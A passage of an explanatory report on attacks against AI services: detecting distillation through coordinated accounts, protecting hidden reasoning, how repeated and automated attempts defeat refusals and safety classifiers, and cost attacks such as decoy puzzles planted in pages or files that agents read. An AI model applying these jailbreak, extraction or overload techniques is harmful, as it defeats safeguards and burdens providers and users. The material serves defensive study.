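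Alibaba's alleged campaign would mostly have stayed within a daily limit of 1,000 exchanges per account, since it averaged about 860 at its peak. A limit of 100 would have severely restricted that campaign, but not Moonshot's forwarded requests, which came to fewer than six per account per day. The lower limit would also hinder honest customers who use coding agents, because an agent sends the model a new request after every tool call.

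### Telling a copier from a customer

Providers therefore look for patterns across accounts. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and to support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Any business might send this prompt, but it becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

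Payment and timing can connect accounts whose prompts look harmless. Anthropic says DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent traffic in step. A program that divides a batch of questions among 100 accounts tends to start and stop them together, whereas unrelated customers are active at different times. Exame reports that Alibaba's accounts shared one fixed prompt for drawing out Claude's reasoning, which let Anthropic attribute the operation to a single coordinated effort.

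OpenAI watches for some of the same behaviour. According to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem*, it uses machine learning and human reviewers to find users who score the model's responses, try to extract its reasoning or generate large amounts of synthetic data. The three agencies suggest comparing an account's usage with its subscription and looking for new accounts that go straight to maximum usage. They say Chinese companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers, which would produce that pattern.

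Most of these signals have innocent explanations. Every request from the wholesaler's email assistant begins with the same system prompt, deals with the same few subjects and appears on the same bill. A company that compares AI products by having one model grade another's answers would also look a lot like one that is copying a model. Providers can't simply block accounts with repetitive traffic, because most software built on their models produces it.

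Forwarding customers' requests makes distillation even harder to detect. The prompts come from real people with real problems, so they are not repetitive like machine-generated ones. Investigators must then rely on payments, network addresses and other traces of the accounts. A company that buys transcripts has no accounts to trace. The Free Press Journal reports that Anthropic accused SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, of training on Claude transcripts from outside data vendors.

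### Why a good detector mostly flags innocent people

Suppose a provider has a million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to copiers. It builds a detector that catches 99% of the copiers and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. The detector finds 990 copiers. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 innocent accounts, which is 9,990. The share of flagged accounts that belong to copiers is

$$\frac{990}{990+9{,}990}\approx 0.09$$

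So about 91% of the flagged accounts are innocent, and a provider that banned all of them would ban ten innocent customers for every copier. Catching the remaining ten copiers would hardly change this ratio, but reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise the copiers' share of flagged accounts to about half.

A second, independent test also helps a great deal. Suppose the provider checks the 10,980 flagged accounts against payment records, with the same error rates. About 980 copiers and 100 innocent customers would remain, so over 90% of the accounts still under suspicion would belong to copiers. This result depends on the two tests being independent, and sometimes they aren't. For example, a firm that gives 200 employees accounts on one company card, with one prompt template, would fail both tests for the same innocent reason.

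This arithmetic favours investigating whole networks, because a group of accounts offers many more facts to compare than a single account. However, a wrong decision about a network also does more harm. According to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), OpenAI acts against the entire network once it has confirmed a violation, and each week it acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts for unauthorised distillation. Without a false-alarm rate, these numbers measure how much OpenAI enforces its rules but give little indication of how accurately it does so.

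### Countermeasures

Stricter identity checks make each fraudulent account more expensive. Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which copiers had exploited most often. Proxy operators can pass the added cost on to their customers, however, and a real person with valid papers can still open an account for somebody else. The checks are also weaker where the provider doesn't deal with the user directly. The three agencies say some resellers automatically obscure information about who is sending a request.

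Sharing information between companies can help them detect copiers who switch from one provider or reseller to another. NSA, CISA and FBI describe software that switches automatically when a provider blocks a route. If one company shares the network addresses or prompt patterns it has found, others can search for them in their own records. Anthropic says that partners who had seen the same actors helped it attribute some of the February campaigns. But an address or a payment card is useful only until the operator replaces it, and a company that exchanges such data with its rivals needs to be fairly sure it isn't exposing its own customers.

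Providers can also make their responses to suspected copiers less useful by subtly altering them, as the three agencies recommend. With the detector above, this would mean giving slightly worse answers to ten innocent customers for every copier. This might be worse for those customers than a ban, because a banned customer knows something is wrong and can complain, while the wholesaler might never find out why its assistant had started to confuse delivery dates. A copier may be more likely to notice, since the agencies say that Chinese companies run quality checks to detect such countermeasures.

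Tests of altered answers can also overstate how well the defence works if the simulated copier trains on whatever it receives. A copier that adjusts its training to the defence recovers much more of the teacher's ability.

The decoy remarks that Dai and Dong propose are true but useless, so they do less harm to a wrongly suspected customer. They also did only modest harm to the copy. The method of Diao and colleagues, which reuses random draws across accounts, avoids the base-rate problem because the provider applies it to everyone and doesn't have to decide who is a copier. It therefore looks like the more promising of the two, although commercial traffic is a much harder test than the experiments so far.

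### Hiding the reasoning

Providers have put the most visible effort into protecting reasoning traces. OpenAI encrypts a trace and sends it to the customer's software, which returns it with the next request so the model can use it. Tom's Hardware explains that this way OpenAI doesn't have to store the trace.

No one has reported breaking the encryption, but a model could read the encrypted blocks of reasoning, and attackers could sometimes get it to reveal their contents. Panfilov and colleagues showed this with models from three companies, and OpenAI observed attackers trying to carry encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another. OpenAI closed a route by which someone who already had another user's encrypted reasoning could recover the text.

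Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* describes how a feature that condenses long conversations still leaked reasoning despite these repairs. The security firm Xint found the leak in August, after OpenAI had added its first protections, and OpenAI fixed it on 23 October. Xint did not train a model on the reasoning it recovered.

On 20 November, OpenAI published test results for newer protections in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. The tests used automated attackers that tried to recover hidden reasoning and adapted to the defences as they went. Attacks on reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with the updated ones. For reasoning from the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to OKDIARIO.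 The averages cover attacks by six models.

OpenAI trained the new model to recognise and refuse extraction attempts, and it uses classifiers to check the model's inputs and outputs, including data the model passes to its tools. It also ties each block of reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If someone rewrites an earlier message, the system discards the reasoning that followed. Older models with weaker protections can no longer read the blocks.

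Even with these safeguards, a persistent attacker might extract some traces. If every attempt had an independent 0.9% chance of success, 16,000 attempts would yield only about 144 traces, compared with about 3,700 at the old rate. But OpenAI designed the attacks and ran the tests itself. It also changed the model and the safeguards together, so it's unclear which change helped more. Attackers outside the company may think of something its six models did not, such as exploiting a feature nobody thought to test, as happened in Xint's leak.

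This secrecy makes it harder for ordinary customers to find out why a model made a mistake. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OpenAI's API users can get summaries of the reasoning but not the original, which shows abandoned approaches and corrections. If the wholesaler's assistant promised a delivery for the wrong week, the developers would want to see that original. A summary may leave out the step where the assistant misread the order, and the developers can't check it against the full reasoning.

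### How much the hidden traces are worth

OpenAI also studied how much someone copying a model gains from seeing its exact reasoning. It trained two students from the same pretrained model on a teacher model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One student received the teacher's exact reasoning. The other received only the final responses, reasoning summaries and tool interactions that a customer normally sees.

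After this initial training, the student with exact traces usually did better on cybersecurity tests. OpenAI then trained both students further by reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards. According to OKDIARIO, the student with exact traces then did better only when it could use the largest amount of computing tested, and the other student did better with less. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* describes this as an advantage at "higher inference budgets", which makes the result sound more favourable to exact traces than it was.

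OpenAI takes the study as a sign that protecting reasoning can limit the spread of dangerous cyber abilities. This is reasonable for copiers with plenty of computing power, who would be the most worrying kind. For copiers with less, the benefit seems to be small or even negative once they train their model further. Both students had learned from the teacher, so the study measures what exact traces add to ordinary answers. It gives providers no reason to expect that hiding the traces will stop distillation, because copiers can still use the answers that customers need to read.

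### What the accused say, and what remains unproven

The accused companies have said little in public. Moonshot denied in July that it had created Kimi K3 by distillation, and declined to comment on Anthropic's September report. DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not reply to NDTV Profit, though it had asked outside normal business hours. China's Commerce Ministry said there was "no factual or legal basis" for accusations of industrial-scale distillation and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese AI companies.

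Both the ministry's denial and the accusations are hard to test. Anthropic says it attributed the February campaigns with high confidence, using network addresses, request metadata and other technical signs. In some cases the metadata allegedly led to specific researchers or matched the public profiles of senior staff. This would be strong evidence if outsiders could examine it, but Anthropic published only a description of it and an approximation of one prompt, without logs or account records. OpenAI also offered no hard evidence for the link to Moonshot, as Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*. The companies have good reasons to withhold some evidence, since publishing more could help copiers avoid detection and might expose customers' data, but readers still have to trust an interested party.

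The government advisory has an inconsistent chronology, which weakens it. The agencies list 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. One of them is GPT-5, which OpenAI didn't release until August 2025, after the stated period had ended. R1 had then been out for months, as the agencies themselves date its release to early 2025. They may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, or combined two periods. The list for Moonshot also oddly includes gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI gives away. These problems don't clear either company, but they suggest that nobody checked the lists very carefully, and that the lists shouldn't be used to work out which model was distilled from which.

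Some evidence comes from researchers outside the companies in the dispute. Panfilov and colleagues tested whether openly available models reproduce the hidden reasoning of closed ones. As The Indian Express' *Can an AI model’s ‘reasoning’ be extracted?* explains, they asked each model 90 questions and supplied the first few words of a closed model's reasoning. On some prompts, Kimi K3's continuations in particular were strikingly similar to those of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A DeepSeek model and Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines, showed no such similarity to Claude Opus.

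This is the best public evidence against Moonshot, and the contrast with the other two models makes coincidence less plausible. But the researchers say that it "cannot causally establish distillation". Moonshot's model could have picked up the same reasoning habits from transcripts that somebody else had collected or published. The negative result for DeepSeek does not rule out distillation either, because a company can train on a rival's final answers without imitating its hidden reasoning.

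It is hard to determine how much of the Chinese companies' progress comes from distillation. Anthropic says their advances depend on it "in significant part". The agencies go further and infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development. But scale is a poor guide to how much the companies benefited. The agencies describe billions of tokens in millions of exchanges, which suggests roughly 1,000 tokens per exchange. At that rate, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February accusation would amount to 150 million tokens, and Alibaba's 151 million exchanges to about 150 billion, while developers train large models on trillions. This comparison doesn't show that the effect was small, because well-chosen examples of reasoning or coding can be far more useful for training than the same amount of ordinary web text.

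The accusers also have something to gain. Anthropic supports US export controls on advanced chips and argues that people who overlook distillation wrongly treat Chinese progress as evidence that the controls have failed. Fortune (2026) sets the company's complaint beside its $1.5 billion settlement with authors who had accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries to train its models. The settlement makes it awkward for Anthropic to object on principle to others training on work without permission, though it has no bearing on whether the company's figures are right. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta publishes some of its models, has defended distillation as an important part of how open-source AI works and warned that restrictions would put the United States at a disadvantage.

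Settling how much distillation contributed would require training the same model with and without the copied answers and comparing the results. Only the accused companies have the data to do that for their own models, and they have little reason to publish what they find.

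## How repeated attempts defeat a model's refusals

Attackers trying to jailbreak a model want an answer its developers trained it to refuse, and they can try again whenever an attempt fails. Companies that copy a model, by contrast, mostly ask for answers it would give any customer.

Repeated attempts can defeat a refusal because refusing is a tendency the model learned in training, not a rule in its code like the one that makes a website reject every wrong password. Developers train the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, which makes the tokens that begin a refusal much more likely after such a request. Other openings remain possible because the formula that turns the model's scores into probabilities gives every token at least a small chance, though some services discard the least likely ones. A model that begins a refusal 99.9% of the time will, on average, begin something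 else once in every 1,000 attempts. If an answer begins helpfully, it tends to continue that way because the model predicts each token from the ones before it.

An attacker who sends the same request again gets a newly sampled response, which may not be a refusal. Rewording the request can do more, because it changes the probability of a refusal. Developers can train a model on only some of the ways to phrase a request, and the model may be less likely to refuse a phrasing unlike any of those in its training.

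### The chance of at least one success

Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One try fails with probability 1 − p, and N tries all fail with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$P_N = 1-(1-p)^N$$

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of getting past a model's refusals, a single test will almost certainly show the model refusing. But an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts, and a 99.3% chance in 5,000. If the developers' training lowers the chance per attempt to 0.01%, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same overall chance of success, which may not be much of an obstacle for a computer program.

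The formula assumes that the tries differ. If a service always chooses the most likely token, sending it the same request 1,000 times amounts to one try. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that the tries need a source of variety, which can be the attacker's wording or randomness in the target.

The same arithmetic applies to the grader, usually another language model, that decides whether an answer counts as harmful. If a grader wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless answers as harmful, then after 1,000 tries per request it will have counted the attack as successful on 63% of requests, even if the model never gives a harmful answer. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports how much the measured success rate of repeating requests word for word depended on the grading. The rate was 100% with a check that only looked for phrases typical of refusals, 50% with a stricter check of the answers'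 content, and 42% in an informal manual review. Even 42% is a poor result for the model's refusals, since the attack did nothing but repeat the request.

### Why success rises more slowly in practice

Some requests are much harder to get answered than others. Suppose a tester tries each of ten requests 1,000 times. If every request had a 0.1% chance of success per try, about 63% of them would be answered at least once. If one request had a 1% chance and the other nine had none, the average would still be 0.1%, but only one request in ten would be answered. Real differences are less stark, but they have the same effect. Progress slows because the easy requests are answered early and the harder ones remain.

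The best-known measurement is in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024). For each of 159 harmful requests, the researchers made small random changes to the letters until the model gave a harmful answer or they had tried 10,000 versions. At least one version worked for 89% of the requests on OpenAI's GPT-4o and 78% on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had answered only 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain wording. The researchers checked every apparent success by hand, but counted partial answers as successes.

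They described the results with a power law,

$$-\log(\text{ASR}) = aN^{-b}$$

where ASR is the attack success rate and a and b are constants fitted to each model. The rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 41% after 100 tries and 78% after 10,000. A curve through these two points has a ≈ 3.2 and b ≈ 0.28, and gives about 62% at 1,000 tries. If every request had been equally hard, a rate of 41% after 100 tries would have meant 99.5% after 1,000.

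After 500 tries on three leading models, random changes to the wording had succeeded between 3.5 and 22 times as often as repeating the same prompt. A version that had worked once worked again only about 20% of the time, so many of the successes were partly due to chance. Even so, an attacker who sends such a version ten more times has an 89% chance of getting another harmful answer.

All of these models are now old, and the percentages are a poor guide to current products. The shape of the curve may stay relevant for longer, because providers want to predict from a small test what a determined attacker could achieve. For text, Hughes and colleagues used the first 1,000 tries to forecast the results at 10,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. Their forecasts were consistently too low for the models that turned out weakest.

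Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, offers a possible explanation for this. He averages the formula for repeated tries over requests of unequal difficulty and assumes that the logarithm of each request's success rate roughly follows a bell curve. The share of requests still unanswered then falls faster than a fixed power law predicts as the number of tries grows. On five open models with three to nine billion parameters, this version predicted results at 10,000 tries from data on 100 tries. Most of his experiments added noise directly to the numbers inside the model, which nobody can do through an ordinary API, but a smaller test with changed letters gave the same pattern. A provider that extrapolates from a fixed power law may therefore underestimate attackers with large budgets.

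### Search that learns from its failures

Random changes to a prompt make no use of the results of earlier tries. In an automated search, software proposes a wording, sends it to the model, scores the response, and uses the score to choose the next wording. If this raises the chance of success per try from 0.1% to 10%, the attacker needs 7 more tries, instead of 693, for an even chance of succeeding at least once.

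The hard part of searching for a wording that gets past a model's safeguards is usually judging how close each attempt came. Two refusals look much the same even if one of the wordings nearly worked, and a classifier that only blocks or allows a message reveals even less. Withholding scores and explanations therefore slows a search but doesn't necessarily stop it, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models' safeguards, showed in February 2026. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that an automated search beat Anthropic's strongest deployed classifiers, although it could see only whether each message was blocked. The search took about 660,000 queries and cost about $330. A similar attack on the classifier that checks inputs to OpenAI's GPT-5 took about 800,000 queries and cost about $210.

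Both searches found universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests instead of one. These are the most useful kind to an attacker, because someone trying to make a weapon would have many questions, and finding a separate jailbreak for each would be slow. A non-expert also couldn't easily tell which of the answers were right.

### Carrying a method to another model

An attacker can also search for ways past a model's refusals on an open model or a distilled copy, where nobody counts queries or closes accounts. Methods found there sometimes work on the target model because developers train their models on much of the same text and teach them to refuse in similar ways, so two companies' training may miss the same phrasing.

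But attacks that work on one model do not always work on another. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an announcement by a research nonprofit, describes a test that combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,500 attacks on each of four models. The attacks yielded 448 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 249 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The developers of the last two models had evidently defended them against the publicly known techniques. An attacker who practises on an open model also learns nothing about a classifier that the provider runs separately, and AISI found classifiers much harder to beat than the models' own refusals.

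Whether an attack transfers between models may not matter much to an attacker who only wants the answer. FAR.AI observes that someone refused by one company's model can take the same request to another's.

### Classifiers as a second check

More refusal training lowers the chance that any one attempt succeeds, but it can't cover every phrasing, and a model that refuses too readily annoys honest users. A classifier adds a separate check. If a jailbreak gets past the model 1% of the time and past the classifier 1% of the time, and the two fail independently, one attempt in 10,000 gets past both. The real success rate will often be higher because the same disguised request can fool both.

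Anthropic has published the most detailed trials of this approach. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what is and isn't permitted. A language model generates examples of both kinds. The developers translate, paraphrase and rewrite these in the style of known jailbreaks, then train two classifiers on them. One checks the user's input. The other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

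To test a prototype safeguard, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions with a single method. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying over two months. None of them got all ten answers at even half the detail an unguarded model would give, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. With an improved version, 4.4% of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreaks succeeded, compared with 86% without it. This version refused an extra 0.38% of real traffic and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

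A public demonstration in February 2025 then let people attack a guarded model. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. By then, 339 people had spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Anthropic notes that the demonstration was easier than a real attack because the company didn't update the classifiers during the week and because an automatic grader told participants whether each answer was good enough, which a criminal could learn only by trying the instructions out.

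Attackers could get past both halves of the system by splitting a request into harmless-looking pieces, or by having the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only to someone who had seen the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. This took more computation, so they added a first screen that needs less and passes only suspicious exchanges to the larger classifier.

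In the final version, the screen is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the model already computes while writing its answer. It takes almost no extra compute and sends about 5.5% of traffic on for a closer look. The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so combining their scores catches more attacks than either would alone.

| System | Computing overhead (original = 100) | Serious flaws found | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
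|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap screen, then larger classifier | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

A "serious flaw" here is an attack that got useful answers to more than five of the eight test questions. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak.

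The saving in computation is large and hard to dispute. The gain in security is less certain, because it is based on very few discoveries of serious flaws. At the original system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up between three and four serious flaws on average, but would have turned up one or none by chance about 12% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues also mention that experts outside the bounty programme broke the version in the third row with automated tools and a great deal of effort.

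A disguise that gets past a model's refusals can also make its answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks of this kind to Claude Opus 4, its score on a test of graduate-level science fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. A jailbreak that makes the model worse at chemistry is less useful for making a chemical weapon. But the gap between the two scores suggests that an attacker who keeps trying might find a disguise that reduces performance less.

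### Looking beyond one exchange

An attacker can spread a request over several messages. Kumari's *Explained* describes a technique that Microsoft researchers named Crescendo, which starts with harmless questions and moves gradually towards restricted material. Microsoft found that Crescendo could get past safety filters in fewer than ten exchanges. Each message may look harmless on its own, so filters have to check the whole conversation.

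Repeated attempts leave more evidence than a single conversation does. AISI's search triggered the classifiers so often that an ordinary customer would probably have lost the account, but AISI used accounts exempt from bans. It recommends monitoring patterns across many interactions, much as providers do to find people copying their models, because a better classifier would only make the search harder. This seems right, although such monitoring wouldn't catch a jailbreak that an attacker has developed elsewhere and uses only once.

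Rapid response means detecting a new attack method in use and training the defences against it before it spreads. Anthropic had to do this publicly in June 2026, after Amazon researchers found a way round the safeguards of Claude Fable 5. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to the model, and the company switched it off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the flaws the model had identified were minor and already known, and other public models could find them too.

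Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). If 1% of attempts still got through and each were independent, 100 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success, so a classifier with this block rate still needs monitoring behind it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that the new classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, and these then go to an older model.

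### How long experts need

UK AISI measures safeguards by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. The experts took 10 minutes to break the earlier system and more than seven hours to break the later one, roughly 40 times as long. Part of the difference is that they used an already published method on the earlier system but had to invent a new one for the later system.

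This comparison shows what a company can achieve with effort, but it doesn't show an industry-wide trend. Both tests concerned biological misuse, which companies defend against most heavily, and AISI often found it much easier to get models to comply with other kinds of harmful request. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the leader of AISI's red team (its group of simulated attackers), the time needed to break different companies' latest models ranges from about 30 minutes to about five hours. More capable models weren't noticeably harder to break. AISI attributes the differences mostly to how much work each company had put into its defences.

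More recent results are mixed. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that AISI's red team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. The biological test the year before had taken at least as long, though the subject was different. Anthropic said in June that testers, including AISI, had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. This would be progress, since AISI had broken every system covered in its earlier report. But the claim comes from the model's developer, which also expects somebody to find such a jailbreak eventually.

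In FAR.AI's July test, finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while more than $14,200 of searching found none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The last figure is a minimum for one set of known techniques and does not measure what an expert with a new idea would have to spend.

### Whether a high price is enough

Anthropic doesn't claim it can prevent every jailbreak. According to IT-Online's *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (2026), it aimed to make jailbreaks of Fable 5 either narrow or very expensive and to detect successful ones quickly. It keeps customers' data for 30 days for this purpose.

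AISI's $330 covered only the queries. Developing the method took months of research, and a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help. That much work would deter a lone amateur, the kind of attacker AISI says Anthropic designed its classifiers to resist, but a government or a well-funded criminal group could easily pay for it.

Account bans make repeated attempts even harder. Suppose half of AISI's 660,000 queries had triggered the classifier, and the provider closed each account after 100 triggers. The search would have used up 3,300 accounts. That would be a serious obstacle for one person with a credit card, but less so for someone renting access to a proxy network of 20,000 accounts, like the one Anthropic found, if its operator was willing to lose some of them.

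The cost of finding a method is also a poor guide to the cost of using it. If someone spends $14,200 on a search and shares the result with 1,000 people, the discovery has cost $14.20 per user, and none of them needs to understand how it works. AISI succeeded in ten minutes with a method that others had already found and published. The Frontier Model Forum rates ease of discovery and ease of use separately in a draft system from November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* explains that the system scores a jailbreak from zero to three on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how widely it applies, how easy it is to deploy and how easy it is to discover. The added ability counts most, so a universal jailbreak of a weak model may deserve a low rating. The Forum is still collecting comments and advises against relying on the system yet.

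Once a jailbreak method is public, the defence depends on how quickly the provider can respond. A company that hosts its own model can retrain a classifier and search its records for people who have used the method. Nobody can do this for a model whose weights are public, because each user runs a separate copy, can turn off any classifier, and can easily remove the trained refusals. According to AISI's report, the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones in 2025. If that gap persists, someone who fails to jailbreak a leading model would have to wait less than a year for an open model with similar abilities.

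## Overload, runaway costs and information leaks in shared services

Every query uses some of a provider's hardware, even when the answer is useless to the sender. Customers share that hardware, so one customer's requests can slow down everyone else's, and small timing differences can reveal what another customer has sent. An attacker can also often make someone else pay for the queries.

### What it takes to serve a request

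A language model handles a request in two stages. It first reads the prompt and computes numbers for each token, called keys and values, which it reuses when it writes later tokens. This stage is fast because the hardware can process many prompt tokens at once. The second stage, writing the answer, is slower. *ThinkTrap* (2025), a study of overload attacks, points out that each new token requires a full pass through the model, so computation, memory use and delay grow roughly in proportion to the length of the answer.

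The server keeps the keys and values in memory until the answer is finished, because recomputing them for every new token would be wasteful. A model with 80 layers that stores 2,048 numbers per token in each layer, at two bytes per number, would need about a third of a megabyte per token. A request with a 100-token prompt and a 500-token answer would need about 0.2 gigabytes by the time it finishes. The same prompt with a 50,000-token answer would need about 16 gigabytes.

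The hardware has to load the model's weights from memory to generate a token, and loading them takes about as long for one user as for dozens. Servers therefore process many users' requests in a batch and generate one token for each at every step. The memory left over for keys and values limits how many requests fit in a batch. A server with 100 gigabytes of this memory could hold about 500 of the short requests above at their full length, but only six of the long ones.

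### Why counting requests is a poor limit

Suppose a provider charges $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. A request with 100 tokens in and 500 out costs about 1 cent, nearly all of it for the output. With 50,000 tokens out, it costs about $1. Under a limit of 1,000 requests a day, one customer could therefore run up about $10 in daily costs and another $1,000. The gap is wider for the most expensive models. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025), since updated with newer models, gives a price of $270 per million output tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which would make the longer answer cost $13.50.

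The person who sends an expensive request often doesn't pay for it. *ReasoningBomb* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that subscribers pay a largely fixed monthly fee, so the provider bears nearly all the cost of any extra computation. A company is in the same position if it pays its model provider by the token but offers its own customers a free or flat-rate assistant.

The idea of attacking a model by driving up its running costs predates chatbots. In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) noticed that inputs of the same size can require very different amounts of time and energy. In their example, a common vocabulary splits the 16-character word "Athazagoraphobia" into four tokens, but one typing mistake raises that to seven. A 16-character string of single letters separated by slashes becomes 16 tokens.

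The researchers searched for expensive inputs with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the slowest inputs from each round and combines them to make new ones. It needs only black-box access and measurements of time or energy. Language models often used 30 times as much energy and time on the resulting "sponges". A 50-character input to Microsoft's Azure translation service raised the response time from one millisecond to six seconds. The researchers assumed that nothing limited how often an attacker could query the service, and the systems they tested are long out of date. Their advice to plan for the worst case instead of the average is still relevant, because today's models control how long they work on a problem.

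### Making a model reason for longer

A model's hidden reasoning can run to thousands of tokens. Liu and colleagues trained one model to write short, natural-sounding prompts that make other models reason for as long as possible. Across ten models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, the prompts led to an average of 18,759 tokens, six to seven times as many as ordinary questions did. Detectors that looked at both the prompt and the response missed more than 98% of these prompts.

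In a simulation, Liu and colleagues made 10% of a server's traffic hostile and capped each response at 32,000 tokens. The hostile requests took up 64.3% of the computing time and roughly halved the number of honest requests the server could handle. If traffic means the number of requests, each hostile one must have used about 16 times as much computing time as an honest one. The researchers did not try to overload a commercial service, which would have harmed its customers.

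The attacker in that study pays for an account and writes the whole prompt. Kumar and colleagues instead hid a decoy puzzle in text that a model would fetch while answering another user's question. The model worked through the puzzle in its hidden reasoning and then answered the original question, usually about as accurately as without the puzzle. That user would notice at most a delay.

The largest increase was on questions about short passages, where OpenAI's o1 model used 7,440 reasoning tokens instead of 160, or 46 times as many. On questions about current facts, it used 7,150 tokens instead of 570, or 13 times as many. The puzzle added nearly the same number of tokens in both cases, so the multipliers differ mostly because the questions about short passages were easier to begin with. At $20 per million tokens, the extra cost would be between 13 and 15 cents per question. The total cost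 would be large only if very many people's assistants read the attacker's page.

Models don't necessarily use the most tokens on the problems people find hardest. Three models averaged 21,080 tokens on a Sudoku and 8,923 on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Kumar and colleagues suspect that models reason longest about tasks with many small steps they can check, because they try again after each failed check.

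The researchers also tested coding agents by planting decoys in files the agents would read. All the finished programs passed their tests, but the agents used more reasoning tokens than usual. OpenCode, an open-source agent running the Kimi K2.6 model, used up to 12.7 times as many, OpenAI's Codex up to 4.3 times, and Anthropic's Claude Code up to 2.8 times. The researchers consider Claude Code the most robust of the three, but its visible output also rose, from about 2,500 tokens to 10,500. Its total output roughly quadrupled, similar to the increase for Codex, so it isn't clear that someone running Claude Code would have been any better off than someone running Codex.

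Kumar and colleagues conclude that newer models are more vulnerable, but their results are mixed. On the questions about current facts, GPT-5 used about 3,600 reasoning tokens under attack, compared with 2,180 for the older o3-mini. Claude Fable 5 used about 3,900, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7. On short passages, however, GPT-5 used fewer tokens than o3-mini (2,940 compared with 4,900). A safer conclusion is that developers have not yet trained this weakness away.

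### Agents that keep going

An agent can waste money without writing a long answer, because it resends its whole context to the model after every tool call. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens to the context, the model reads 1,000 tokens, then 2,000, and so on, for a total of 15,000 over five turns. At $4 per million tokens, this costs 6 cents. Over 40 turns, the model reads 820,000 tokens, which costs $3.28, or about 55 times as much for eight times as many turns.

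*Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) describes an attack in which the attacker runs a tool that an agent uses and changes it so that each job takes many more calls than necessary. The agent still completes the task correctly, but in the experiment the cost per query rose by a factor of up to 658. Capping the length of each answer helps little because the extra usage is spread over many answers. The experiment used an emulator with prepared tool responses, so an agent in real use might give up sooner or behave differently in other ways.

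A tool can keep an agent busy even when its output is accurate. In one test in *OverServe* (2026), a tool correctly reported the constantly changing status of a job, and the agent kept checking it. The agent made 40 tool calls, 36 of them to ask for the status, and stopped only because it had used up its budget of 40 turns. With another tool, the agent made 42 calls in each of two runs, which the study counts as an 8.4-fold amplification, and again hit the limit.

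| Study | What the attacker controls | What increased | By how much |
|---|---|---|---|
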